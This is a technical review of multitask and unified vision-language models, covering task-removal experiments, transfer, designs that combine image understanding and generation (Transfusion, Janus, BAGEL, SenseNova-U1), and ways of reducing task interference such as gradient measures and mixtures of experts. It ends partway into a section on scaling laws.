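| Grounding, repeated about six times to match the total above | 85.2 |

Adding VQA data improved grounding by 2.2 points, so some transfer seems to occur. But repeating the grounding examples improved it by 5.8 points.

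Removal experiments have other weaknesses. Removing a task frees capacity in the network, so the other tasks may improve even if the removed task never conflicted with them. It usually also removes the task's images and labels. If two tasks train the same skill, removing only one may have little effect. Training is expensive, so researchers often train each version only once, even though two runs on identical data can give slightly different scores. Some researchers instead compare the gradients of different tasks, which measures conflict during training rather than its effect on scores.

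### Removing tasks from OFA

Wang and colleagues trained the 182-million-parameter version of OFA for 250,000 steps on all eight tasks, then trained four more versions, each without part of that training mix. They fine-tuned every version on each benchmark, so the scores measure how well each mix prepares a model for fine-tuning.

| Removed | COCO captions, CIDEr | VQA | ImageNet | Image generation, FID (lower is better) |
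|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 135.6 | 76.0 | 82.2 | 20.8 |
| Detection | 133.3 | 75.4 | 81.4 | 20.9 |
| Grounding and grounded captioning | 134.2 | 75.5 | 82.0 | 21.2 |
| Image infilling | 136.3 | 76.3 | 81.8 | 23.2 |
| Text infilling | 134.8 | 75.6 | 83.2 | 20.3 |

Detection was the most useful of these tasks for captions and VQA. Removing it lowered scores by 2.3 CIDEr points on captions, 0.6 points on VQA and 0.8 on ImageNet. Removing the two grounding tasks lowered scores by 1.4 CIDEr points on captions and 0.5 points on VQA. Wang and colleagues concluded that tasks involving regions help a model link words with specific parts of an image. That's plausible, but the detection data also supplied about 3 million images with labelled objects, and some of the benefit may have come from the labels rather than from drawing boxes. The experiment also never removed detection and grounding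 together. Both link words to boxes, so each may have partly made up for the loss of the other.

In OFA, pretraining on image infilling improved image generation but slightly harmed captioning and VQA. Wang and colleagues thought that learning to output image codes made the decoder worse at producing text. Later controlled studies of understanding and generation tested this idea directly. The gain in image generation is unsurprising because infilling was OFA's only training in producing image codes before fine-tuning, yet removing it worsened FID by only 2.4 points.

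Removing text infilling raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.0 point but lowered the caption and VQA scores. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so the sampling error of an 82 percent score is about 0.17 points. The choice of test images therefore probably doesn't explain the 1.0-point gain, though it could easily explain the 0.2-point change from removing grounding. Variation between training runs could be larger, but one run per version isn't enough to measure it.

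### Removing groups of tasks from Unified-IO

Lu and colleagues removed groups of tasks from the training of the 776-million-parameter Unified-IO. They shortened each run so that the remaining groups kept roughly the same number of examples. For example, image synthesis supplied 18.7 percent of the examples, so the run without it took 200,000 steps instead of 250,000. They didn't fine-tune the models afterwards.

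| Group removed | Categorization | Localization | VQA | Human joints | Surface normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 63.4 | 65.7 | 69.2 | 40.7 |
| Image synthesis | 52.7 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 18.3 | 42.2 |
| Sparse labelling | 52.6 | – | 64.1 | – | 38.5 |
| Dense labelling | 49.5 | 62.4 | 65.6 | 66.7 | – |
| Image classification | – | 63.1 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 39.1 |
| Image captioning | 49.7 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 39.2 |
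| Vision and language | 50.9 | – | – | 70.0 | 38.2 |
| Language tasks | 56.1 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 69.3 | 39.9 |
| Restoring damaged text | 52.9 | 64.7 | 66.7 | 70.2 | 39.9 |

A dash means there is no score, usually because the removed group contained the task. Including the three tests not shown here, the experiment produced 55 scores after removals. Of these, 52 were within 2.5 points of the full model's score. Across all 55, 26 were higher and 29 were lower. Lu and colleagues took the small changes as evidence that one architecture can support very different tasks, but they also imply that most groups did little to help the others.

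The main exception is human joint estimation, whose score fell from 69.2 to 18.3 when image synthesis was left out of training. Lu and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that the model drew the joints of a standing person even on people in very different postures. It seemed to have learned a typical pose and to be placing joints without using the image. The model first draws a box around each person and then places the joints. Localization barely changed, so the failure was probably in the second stage.

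Lu and colleagues suggested that image synthesis, perhaps especially filling in missing parts of pictures, helps a model learn to predict locations. Performance on localization and referring expressions also fell slightly without image synthesis, which fits this explanation. Still, joint estimation made up only 0.7 percent of the full training mix, and a single run may have settled on the typical pose by chance. Repeating the run would show whether image synthesis reliably prevents the model from doing so.

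Categorization rose from 50.3 to 56.1 without the language tasks. Lu and colleagues suspected that classifying sentences had interfered with classifying images, and OFA's better ImageNet score without text infilling is consistent with this. But categorization improved in five of the seven runs that measured it, so the full model's 50.3, on which all the comparisons depend, may simply have been a low result. A model of the same size also reached 57.0 after the full 500,000 steps with the language tasks included, so removing them may have made categorization faster to learn without raising the score it could eventually reach.

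Removing captioning from training raised the VQA score from 65.7 to 68.0. Lu and colleagues argued that writing free-form text takes up a lot of capacity, while VQA needs only short answers. A larger model might have had enough capacity for both, but they lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with their 2.9-billion-parameter version.

### New concepts

A stronger claim for joint training is that it lets a model use what it learns about an object in one task to perform another task. A model trained on captions about hydrants might then be able to segment a hydrant without having been trained on hydrant masks. Lu and colleagues thought it very likely that Unified-IO transferred knowledge this way, and cited its scores on unfamiliar concepts in GRIT as evidence.

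In GRIT, a concept is "new" if it is missing from a set of common training datasets that includes COCO, ImageNet and Visual Genome. Each pair of scores below gives the score for familiar concepts first, then the score for new ones.

| Model | Localization | Segmentation | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 51.9 / 40.8 | 44.9 / 0.3 | – |
| GPV-1 | 48.3 / 37.8 | – | 58.4 / 74.0 |
| GPV-2 | 54.6 / 54.2 | – | 69.8 / 81.7 |
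| Unified-IO, 71 million parameters | 47.5 / 61.5 | 37.4 / 48.5 | 59.0 / 72.5 |
| Unified-IO, 2.9 billion parameters | 65.6 / 74.4 | 53.0 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 90.2 |

Mask R-CNN almost completely fails to segment objects that are absent from the common datasets, while Unified-IO does better on them than on familiar objects. Mask R-CNN had trained only on those datasets. Unified-IO had already seen many of the other objects because it had also trained on Open Images, which has boxes for hundreds of categories, and LVIS, which has masks for over a thousand. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that this broad coverage helped.

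The new examples also seem easier in some tasks. GPV-1 trained only on the common datasets, yet scored 15.6 points higher on the new VQA questions than on the familiar ones. So a high score on new concepts doesn't by itself show generalisation. Unified-IO's advantage could come from wider data coverage rather than transfer between tasks. To test for transfer, researchers could remove every hydrant box and mask from the training data, leave hydrants in the captions and questions, and ask the model to segment a hydrant.

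### New tasks

Wang and colleagues claimed that OFA could also transfer to tasks it had never trained on. Their main example was grounded question answering, in which a question refers to part of an image by its location tokens. When asked for the colour of the car in two different regions, OFA answered "tan" for one and "gray" for the other. Wang and colleagues gave examples but no accuracy for this task, so it's unclear how often the model used the region correctly. The task also combines two tasks OFA had trained on separately, answering questions and describing a region given by location tokens.

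Wang and colleagues measured OFA's zero-shot performance on language tasks, meaning its performance without fine-tuning on them. OFA scored 71.6 percent at classifying the sentiment of a sentence, but stayed below 60 percent on tasks that required comparing two sentences. On RTE, a yes-or-no task, it scored 56.7 percent, only slightly better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suspected that these low scores came from the lack of sentence pairs in the pretraining data. They also found that small changes to the instructions could greatly affect the results. On visual entailment, which has three possible answers, the same model scored 49.2 percent before fine-tuning and 89.2 percent after.

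Gou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture of Cluster-Conditional LoRA Experts for Vision-Language Instruction Tuning*, measured transfer to unseen benchmarks more systematically. They fine-tuned InstructBLIP on captioning data, on VQA data and on both, then tested each version on seven benchmarks it hadn't trained on. The version trained on both scored highest on only two. One was TextVQA, whose questions are about text in photographs. It requires a model to use words detected in an image, which InstructBLIP learned from the captioning data, and to answer questions, which it learned from the VQA data.

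On the other five benchmarks, the better of the two narrower models beat the joint model. That comparison is somewhat biased against the joint model, because the researchers chose the better narrower model after seeing the results. A user with a new task wouldn't know which one to choose.

### Adding tasks to newer models

More recent experiments have found larger effects when the added task trains a particular skill. Assouel, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *PGT*, drew coloured boxes, circles and lettered points on ordinary training images and added a question about them to each sample, such as which of points A, B and C is closest to D. The number of training samples stayed the same. The table gives average accuracy for a model built on the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.

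| Added tasks | Spatial relations | Counting | Depth | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 52.5 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| All four | 75.7 | 55.2 | 72.9 | 62.2 |
| All except relations | 66.0 | 54.0 | 68.4 | 61.7 |
| All except counting | 73.9 | 51.5 | 69.3 | 61.9 |
| All except distance | 72.8 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 61.9 |
| All except analogy | 76.0 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 61.5 |

Removing the distance task lowered the depth score by 11 points, erasing nearly all the improvement, even though the task measures distance only across the flat image. Assouel and colleagues suggested that the model uses a shared mechanism for both kinds of distance. Part of the gain may instead come from practice with marked points, because one of the depth benchmarks, BLINK, also marks points on the image with letters. Removing any one of the other three tasks lowered the depth score by about 4 points, much less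 than the drop for distance, but smaller effects in the table are hard to interpret. General question answering hardly changed in any version.

The added tasks don't need photographs. Assouel and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 5,000 images of shapes on a plain grey background, and its score on a 3D benchmark rose from 71.5 to 79.3. The same amount of real data, which included examples of 3D distances, raised it to 79.9.

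Captioning and question answering can help each other too. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models on different mixes of video data. A model trained only on captions scored 35.8 on captioning, while one also trained on other video data scored 39.5. Adding detailed captions to existing academic datasets raised average question-answering accuracy from 62.9 to 65.3. Lu and colleagues found the opposite when they removed captioning from Unified-IO, though the models, captions and tests all differ. Clark and colleagues also reduced the weight of long answers in the loss so that captions of several thousand tokens wouldn't dominate training.

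Their gains in grounding were smaller when tasks shared only weights. Training on pointing as well as tracking raised the average tracking score from 64.9 to 65.7. Pointing helped counting much more when the model used it as part of its answer. The model got 34.5 percent of the counts right on their own video benchmark when it pointed to each object before giving the total, compared with 28.1 percent when it gave the total directly. On another counting benchmark, the two methods were almost equal. A model that writes everything as one sequence can use the output of one task as a step in another, so it benefits from the shared interface as well as the shared weights.

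Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, addressed the problem of single runs. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on each of 13 visual tasks in turn, with four random seeds, and tested every model on all the tasks. They measured transfer as the share of the remaining errors that fine-tuning removed:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{100 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

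An improvement from 80 to 85 percent therefore counts as 0.25, while one from 40 to 45 counts as only 0.08.

Positive and negative transfer were both common. Training models to match corresponding parts of similar objects, such as the ears of two cats, helped other tasks at every model size. Training them to match parts with the same function tended to harm other tasks, most clearly in the two smaller models. Average positive transfer increased with model size, but negative transfer showed no consistent trend. Sachdeva and colleagues found nine tasks that all helped one another in the 32-billion-parameter model.

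All 13 tests were multiple choice, so some of the apparent transfer may reflect practice with the question format. The losses may also overstate how much tasks would interfere in joint training, because fine-tuning on a single task can make a model forget others, while joint training includes examples of every task.

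## Must text and images be predicted in the same way?

OFA and Unified-IO generated every output one token at a time, from one vocabulary, with one loss. Most later models that output both text and images keep only part of this design. They still place text and images in one sequence, but many generate the images by a different method, and some use different weights for them.

The architecture and the training data changed too. OFA and Unified-IO were encoder-decoders trained mainly on labelled tasks. Since 2024, most such models have been decoder-only, which lets developers reuse the design of a large language model and often its weights. *Show-o* (Xie, Mao and colleagues, 2024), for example, builds on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model and adds 8,192 vectors for image codes. The training data is now mostly plain text and captioned images, rather than boxes and depth maps. The same captioned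 photograph can teach a model to generate images when the caption comes first, or to write captions when the image comes first.

### Images as ordinary tokens

The most direct successors to Unified-IO keep the single vocabulary. Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, converts every image into codes that a decoder-only transformer processes and generates like words. The loss is cross-entropy for both codes and words.

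*Emu3* (2024) applies this method to text, images and video with 8 billion parameters. Its tokenizer turns a 512 by 512 image into 4,096 codes from a codebook of 32,768. These codes take up 7,680 bytes, about 1 percent of the uncompressed image's size, whereas Unified-IO's codes took up about 0.2 percent. The extra detail requires 4,096 decoding steps per image instead of 256. So many image tokens would also dominate the training loss, so *Emu3* gives them half the weight of text tokens.

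After pretraining, Emu3 was fine-tuned separately for generation and for understanding, so its headline results, like OFA's, don't come from a single set of weights.

The all-token design is still in use. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes how Emu3.5 extends the same objective to much more video and identifies the tokenizer as the bottleneck.

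### Denoising a picture instead of writing it

Image patches, unlike words in a text, have no natural order. *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) kept next-token prediction for text but used diffusion for images, within one transformer.

The image first passes through a variational autoencoder (VAE), which resembles a VQ-GAN without the codebook. It compresses a 256 by 256 image into a 32 by 32 grid, with eight continuous numbers at each position. The basic version of Transfusion groups these positions in fours, so the transformer receives 256 vectors.

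During training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the compressed image $x_0$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the noise increases. Suppose that one value in the image is 0.8, the noise is −0.5 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64. The transformer then receives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34 and has to predict the noise, −0.5. The image loss is the squared error of this prediction, and the full loss is

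$$L = L_{text} + 5\,L_{image}$$

To produce an illustrated answer, the model writes text until it outputs a marker for the start of an image. The program then appends vectors of pure noise, and the model denoises them all together over 250 steps before it returns to writing text.

Each text token can use only earlier positions, but the patches of an image can all use one another. In a 760-million-parameter version, letting patches do this was enough to improve the FID from 61.3 to 20.3. It removes, for images, a limit that Raffel and colleagues had found in how decoder-only models process their input.

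Zhou and colleagues also compared diffusion with Chameleon's method. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with each method on the same amount of data, using autoencoders that differed only in whether they had a codebook.

| Measure | Chameleon's method | Transfusion | Compute Transfusion needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text benchmarks, accuracy | 59.1 | 61.5 | 60% |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 18.0 | 27.2 | 22% |
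| Image generation, FID (lower is better) | 29.6 | 16.8 | 3% |

The improvement in images was large, and probably understated, because Zhou and colleagues used a sampling setting that suited Chameleon better. The improvement in text is more surprising, since both models handle text in the same way. In a smaller experiment, adding images by diffusion lowered text accuracy from 53.7 to 51.7, while Chameleon's method lowered it to 48.9. Of that 4.8-point loss, 1.8 points came from changes that Chameleon needs for stable training, including the normalised queries and keys that Unified-IO 2 also used. The other 3.0 came from training on image codes. Zhou and colleagues suggested that words and image codes may compete for probability in the shared output layer, or that diffusion may take up less of the network's capacity.

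Many later models replace diffusion with flow matching, which follows a straight line from noise to image:

$$z_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon, \qquad v = x - \epsilon$$

The model learns to predict the velocity $v$, the direction from the noise to the image. With the same two values and $t$ = 0.6, the model receives 0.28 and the correct velocity is 1.3. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.4 of the path gives 0.28 + 0.52 = 0.8, the original value. Real predictions are less exact, so the model takes several smaller steps.

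Show-o is a compromise between the two approaches. It keeps image codes, 256 per picture, but predicts them in parallel over several rounds. Every position starts as a mask token. In each round, the model predicts all the missing codes, keeps the ones with the highest confidence and masks the rest again. Training hides a random share of the codes and applies cross-entropy only to those. Generation takes about 20 times fewer steps than writing one code at a time. As with LocateAnything's box coordinates, codes chosen in the same round can't depend on one another, but later rounds can take the earlier choices into account.

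### Why reading and drawing use different features

To answer "What is the man jumping over?", a model needs compact information about the objects in a photograph and how they relate. To redraw the photograph, it also needs the texture of the grass and the exact edge of the man's shirt. A tokenizer trained to rebuild images keeps this fine detail but loses some of the information about objects and their relations.

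Show-o's results illustrate the problem. It scored 69.4 on VQA when it received images as codes, and 74.7 when Xie and colleagues gave it features from CLIP instead. The higher score is close to the 75.3 of an understanding-only model built on the same language model.

*Janus* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is designed around separate image encodings for understanding and generation. For understanding, images go through SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. For generation, the model represents images as ordinary VQ codes, using 576 for a 384 by 384 picture. A small adapter converts each kind of input into vectors for the same 1.3-billion-parameter transformer. The loss is still cross-entropy, but image codes have their own output layer, so words and codes no longer share one probability distribution.

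They compared this design with two versions that used a single tokenizer for both purposes. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of image understanding.

| Image encoding | MMBench | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VQ codes for both | 35.0 | 8.72 |
| Codes trained to keep meaning, for both | 52.7 | 7.11 |
| SigLIP for reading, VQ codes for drawing | 69.4 | 8.53 |

Splitting the encoders nearly doubled the understanding score without hurting generation. But SigLIP had already been trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so some of the improvement probably came from that training. A better shared tokenizer (middle row) can recover about half of the difference, and it gave the best FID of the three, though Wu and colleagues noted that its encoder was considerably larger than the one Janus uses for generation.

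### Separate weights, shared attention

Janus separates the encoders but sends everything through the same transformer layers. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025) introduced BAGEL, which separates the layers too. BAGEL is a mixture of transformers, with one set of weights for understanding and another for generation.

Each token has a fixed type, $m(i)$, which determines the weights it uses. Text and images to be understood have one type, and the image under construction has the other. A layer works as follows:

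1. It computes a query, key and value for each token with the weights for that token's type:

$$q_i = W_Q^{m(i)}x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K^{m(i)}x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V^{m(i)}x_i$$

2. It computes attention across the whole sequence, regardless of type. A patch of the new picture can therefore draw on the value vector of the word "yellow", although different weights produced it.
3. It passes each result through the feed-forward layers for that token's type.

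"Shared attention" means that the tokens can use one another's information, not that they share attention weights. *VL-BEiT* (2022) had a milder version of this split, with separate feed-forward layers for images and text but the same attention weights. In a mixture of transformers, a token's type determines where it is sent, whereas in the more common mixture of experts, the network learns where to send each token.

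BAGEL has 14 billion parameters but uses only 7 billion for any one token, according to *G²TR* (2026). This split roughly doubles the memory needed for weights without doubling the computation per token. BAGEL's losses are cross-entropy for text and the squared error of the flow-matching velocity for images (*Visual-Aware CoT*, 2025).

An image can take two paths into BAGEL. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Generative Tuning for Unified Multimodal Models*, set out which one each task uses:

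| Task | What the model receives besides the text |
|---|---|
| "What colour is the hydrant?" | Semantic features of the photograph |
| "Draw a yellow hydrant" | Noise |
| "Make the hydrant blue" | Semantic features, VAE vectors of the photograph and noise |

Editing requires both paths because the model has to identify the hydrant and also reproduce everything around it.

BAGEL uses a mixture of transformers, in which the image tokens can use the text and earlier images at every layer. Connecting a language model to a separate image generator would have been simpler, but BAGEL's developers argued that the connection creates a bottleneck, because everything the generator needs must fit through it.

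### Pixels in, pixels out

BAGEL still depends on a pretrained image encoder and a VAE. *SenseNova-U1*, an open model from May 2026, removes both. Two small convolutional layers turn each 32 by 32 pixel patch into one vector, and a small output network turns the transformer's output back into pixels. A 2,048 by 2,048 pixel picture takes 4,096 vectors, as many as Emu3 needs for a picture with one-sixteenth the pixels.

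Its developers call this interface "near-lossless". A patch contains 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 × 3), and each vector in the 8-billion-parameter version contains 4,096 numbers, so it can hold nearly all of the detail. The vectors in their other version contain only 2,048 numbers, so some compression is likely.

SenseNova-U1 is also a mixture of transformers, and its first version has 8.2 billion parameters for each type of token. In joint training, the flow-matching loss on pixels has ten times the weight of the text loss. Noisy image patches can attend to all earlier text and clean images, but text and clean images can't attend to noisy patches. This avoids a weakness of Transfusion, which added noise to images even when the model had to caption them. Limiting that noise raised the CIDEr score of a 760-million-parameter Transfusion model from 25.4 to 29.4.

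The first SenseNova-U1 sometimes left a visible grid in its images, which the developers attributed to the output network producing each patch independently. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), released in September, lets neighbouring patches exchange information before the model produces the final pixels. It also adds a perceptual loss, as Esser and colleagues had done for the VQ-GAN. The new version can produce images up to 4,096 by 4,096 pixels.

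Removing the encoders didn't lead the developers to merge the weights. They write that "architectural unification does not imply parameter sharing everywhere".

### Does splitting defeat the purpose?

*AIA* (2025) argues that this trend undermines the purpose of a unified model. If understanding and generation share less, each has less chance to help the other. A model with two image encoders also has to convert a diagram it has drawn to pixels and encode it again before reasoning about it.

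The researchers behind the study examined attention between images and text to find out why splitting works. For image generation, they added up the attention that each image token gives to text tokens, then averaged over image tokens and attention heads:

$$I_l = \frac{1}{HQ}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{l,h,q,k}$$

Here $l$ is the layer, and $H$, $Q$ and $K$ are the numbers of heads, image tokens and text tokens. If a patch gives weights of 0.3 and 0.1 to two words and 0.6 to other patches, its contribution is 0.4. For understanding, they measured attention from text to image instead. They averaged the results over 100 samples.

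In Emu3, Janus-Pro (a larger Janus) and BAGEL, layers with relatively strong attention between text and image in one task tended to have weak attention between them in the other. More splitting moved each task's pattern closer to that of a strong model for that task alone, but the two patterns remained opposed. The researchers concluded that splitting lets the model act more like two specialists without resolving the conflict between the tasks.

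They then tried to get the same effect without splitting anything, by adding a loss that pushes each layer's attention towards a target taken from Qwen3-VL for understanding and HunyuanImage-3.0 for generation. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, and GenEval checks whether generated pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions.

| Model | MMBench | POPE | GenEval |
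|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, fine-tuned on both tasks | 61.4 | 77.3 | 0.60 |
| The same with the attention loss | 64.8 | 82.7 | 0.67 |
| Janus-Pro, trained further | 71.5 | 88.1 | 0.80 |
| The same with the attention loss | 75.6 | 89.8 | 0.81 |
| BAGEL | 85.0 | – | 0.88 |

The attention loss clearly helped, so at least part of the deficit in less divided models comes from how they are trained. BAGEL remained well ahead, but its data and size also differ, so the table can't show how much of its lead comes from splitting.

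The link between attention patterns and performance is also weaker than the study suggests. Emu3's generation score improved the most, yet its generation pattern only roughly followed the target. Janus-Pro's GenEval score fell to 0.76 when the researchers took the generation target from FLUX, a strong image generator, so resembling a specialist is not enough to improve generation. The best target, HunyuanImage-3.0, was itself trained as a unified model, which makes it an odd example of single-task behaviour. The researchers also acknowledge that opposite patterns might be correct for a unified model, which can identify its task from the input.

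The study also doesn't measure any benefit that BAGEL lost by predicting text and images in different ways. BAGEL can still alternate between text and pictures, adding each result to the sequence before continuing, though encoding a picture again takes time. The pixel-based design reduces this time because a finished picture can go back into the model without a separate image encoder.

The two tasks may also have more in common than their attention patterns suggest. In *Accelerating Unified Multimodal Models with Core-Expansion Routing and Unified Computation Scheduling*, Zhan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to select the most important tokens in Show-o2, a successor to Show-o. On understanding inputs, the network trained for generation selected 84 percent of the tokens that the understanding network selected. On generation inputs, the understanding network selected 84 percent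 of the generation network's tokens early in the denoising and 78 percent late in it. The significance of this overlap depends on what share of the tokens each network selected, because two random halves of a sequence would overlap by 50 percent on average.

### What is still sequence-to-sequence?

All these models write text one token at a time and train on it with cross-entropy. For captions, answers and boxes written as text, they are still sequence-to-sequence in the original sense. They differ in how they handle images:

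| Model | Image to be understood | Image to be generated | Loss for images | Transformer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Emu3 | Codes | Codes, one at a time | Cross-entropy | Shared |
| Janus | SigLIP features | Codes, one at a time | Cross-entropy | Shared |
| Show-o | Codes | Codes, many per round | Cross-entropy on masked codes | Shared |
| Transfusion | VAE vectors | VAE vectors, all together | Diffusion | Shared |
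| BAGEL | Semantic features, plus VAE vectors for editing | VAE vectors, all together | Flow matching | Separate |
| SenseNova-U1 | Pixels | Pixels, all together | Flow matching | Separate |

Only Chameleon and Emu3 keep the whole original idea. Janus still generates images as sequences of codes, but with a separate encoder and output layer. Show-o keeps the shared vocabulary but drops the fixed order. In the last three models, the sequence holds everything the model has received or produced so far, but the model refines each new image as a whole block.

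BAGEL reserves its generation weights for one kind of output, which earlier unified models tried to avoid doing, although these weights aren't a task head. The designs are most alike in their interface. In *UniMore*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) could apply one post-training method to BAGEL, Janus-Pro and Show-o2 because all three accept the same pairs of text and images, even though each needed its own image loss.

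SenseNova-U1 runs as two programs, often on separate processors. One handles text and image understanding, and the other generates images. Users send requests to a single interface, and the first program passes its stored keys and values to the second. This exchange makes the model more closely integrated than OmniGen2, a 2025 system in which a frozen vision-language model guides a separately trained image generator.

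## Why do tasks compete inside a shared model, and what reduces it?

BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 use separate weights for generating images, which roughly doubles the memory they need for weights. Whether this is worthwhile depends on why tasks interfere. If the network is too small to learn both tasks well, a larger one should solve the problem. But if the tasks pull the same weights in opposite directions, each task may need some weights of its own.

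### Measuring conflict with gradients

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, so training moves the weights the opposite way. When two tasks share weights, a training step for one also changes the loss of the other. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Uni-Perceiver-MoE*, used this to measure the effect of task $j$ on task $i$:

$$I_{i,j} = \frac{\text{fall in task } i\text{'s loss after a step for task } j}{\text{fall in task } i\text{'s loss after a step for task } i}$$

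All steps have the same length, so only their direction matters. A score of 1 means that a step for task $j$ helps task $i$ as much as a step for task $i$ does, and a negative score means that a step for task $j$ harms task $i$.

For example, suppose that a network has only two weights, and that the gradients are (1, 0) for task 1 and (−0.5, 1) for task 2. A small step of length $\lambda$ for task 1 lowers the first weight by $\lambda$, which lowers task 1's loss by $\lambda$. A step of the same length for task 2 raises the first weight by 0.45$\lambda$ and lowers the second by 0.89$\lambda$. Task 1 is indifferent to the second weight, but the change in the first raises its loss by 0.45$\lambda$. The score is therefore

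$$I_{1,2} = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert\,\lVert g_2 \rVert} = \frac{-0.5}{1 \times 1.118} \approx -0.45$$

With one gradient per task, this is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Zhu and colleagues averaged over 100 batches per task. Gradients also differ between batches of the same task, so the averages can fall outside the range from −1 to 1.

They applied the measure to Uni-Perceiver, a transformer without task heads. Unlike OFA, it selects an answer by comparing its representation of the input with its representations of the candidate answers. The scores are for two feed-forward blocks of the smallest version:

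| Task affected | Task taking the step | 4th block | 12th block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Restoring masked text | −0.57 | −2.91 |
| Image classification | Captioning | 1.29 | −2.45 |
| Restoring masked text | Image classification | 0.07 | −1.65 |
| Restoring masked text | Captioning | 0.68 | −1.05 |
| Captioning | Image classification | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Captioning | Restoring masked text | 0.01 | 0.19 |

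In the shallower block, captioning helped both other tasks. In the deeper block, image classification and text restoration strongly interfered with each other, and captioning harmed both. The conflict between image classification and text tasks is consistent with experiments on OFA and Unified-IO, in which removing some of the language training improved image classification.

But some opposition between task gradients is normal in any model that has finished joint training. Training on two tasks settles where their gradients cancel out, so unless both gradients are zero, they must point in opposite directions. The negative scores therefore show that the weights at that point were a compromise between the tasks, but not how much accuracy either task had lost.

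### What conditional experts recovered

Zhu and colleagues measured how sharing weights affects accuracy by comparing fully shared weights with a separate set for each task. They also tested a compromise in which each layer has several "experts", or alternative sets of weights, and a small gate selects two for each token.

An ordinary mixture of experts chooses experts by the content of each token. The preferred version of the method instead uses eight yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the task's input includes images, whether its output includes text and whether the token comes from an image. A new task can use the same attributes, so it needs no experts of its own. The method also adds no computation when the model is in use, because tokens with the same attributes get the same expert weights. If those weights are 0.6 and 0.3 for experts $W_1$ and $W_2$, the program can compute $0.6W_1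 + 0.3W_2$ once and store it as an ordinary layer.

The last accuracy measure in the table is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among, so lower is better.

| Weights | ImageNet accuracy | COCO captions, BLEU-4 | Text perplexity | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 68.3 | 18.2 | 5.86 | 1.0× |
| Separate for each task | 73.5 | 20.4 | 4.48 | 1.0× |
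| Experts chosen by token content | 72.7 | 20.9 | 4.96 | 2.2× |
| Experts chosen by modality | 72.6 | 21.8 | 5.06 | 1.0× |
| Experts chosen by attributes | 73.3 | 23.0 | 4.56 | 1.0× |

Attribute-based experts recovered about 95 percent of the lost performance on ImageNet and text. On captions, they did better than separate weights, presumably because the tasks could still share what was useful.

The gain from experts may not come from resolving conflicts between tasks, because experts also add parameters. Choosing experts by token content recovered 85 percent of the drop in ImageNet performance without using any information about the task. The fully shared model also scored lower than separate weights on the training images, 47.3 against 53.3, so it hadn't overfitted and may have been too small.

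Increasing model size alone didn't remove the need for experts in Uni-Perceiver, which suggests that limited size isn't the only reason tasks compete. The gain from experts on ImageNet did fall, from 5.0 points in the smallest version to 1.1 and then 0.7 in the two larger ones, though the larger models had experts in only half of their layers, which may account for part of the drop. But between the two larger versions, the gain rose from 2.3 points to 2.6 on video classification and from 1.8 to 3.2 on MNLI, a language task.

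### Choosing image encoders as well

Experts can also deal with conflicts over how a model represents images. *MoME* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorted 24 datasets into four groups: general questions and captions, locating objects from descriptions, describing regions, and reading documents. A model trained on all four groups did worse on three of them than models trained on each group alone.

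They then gave a language model three image encoders. CLIP was the best for general tasks, DINOv2 for locating objects and Pix2Struct for documents.

| Image encoders | General | Locating objects | Documents | Average of all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 75.0 | 61.4 | 30.8 | 56.5 |
| Pix2Struct alone | 40.8 | 39.3 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| All three, added together | 70.4 | 74.9 | 32.8 | 58.9 |
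| All three, aligned and then added | 74.4 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 62.9 |
| All three, aligned and weighted by instruction | 79.1 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 69.4 |

Adding the encoders' features together made the model much worse at documents than Pix2Struct alone. With a router that weights each encoder based on the instruction, the model did better than any single encoder in every group. About half of the 12.9-point improvement over CLIP came from having more encoders with properly aligned features, and the other half came from the router. Shen and colleagues also added small experts to the language model and selected one per layer based on the instruction. These designs keep one interface for every task, but part of the model now depends on the task.

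### A law for when joint training pays

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues wanted to predict when training on two modalities would stop being a disadvantage. Their models resembled Chameleon, but some also handled speech as tokens.

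For a single modality $j$, they used a standard law, with $N$ for the number of parameters and $D_j$ for the number of training tokens:

$$L(N, D_j) = E_j + A_j N^{-\alpha_j} + B_j D_j^{-\beta_j}$$

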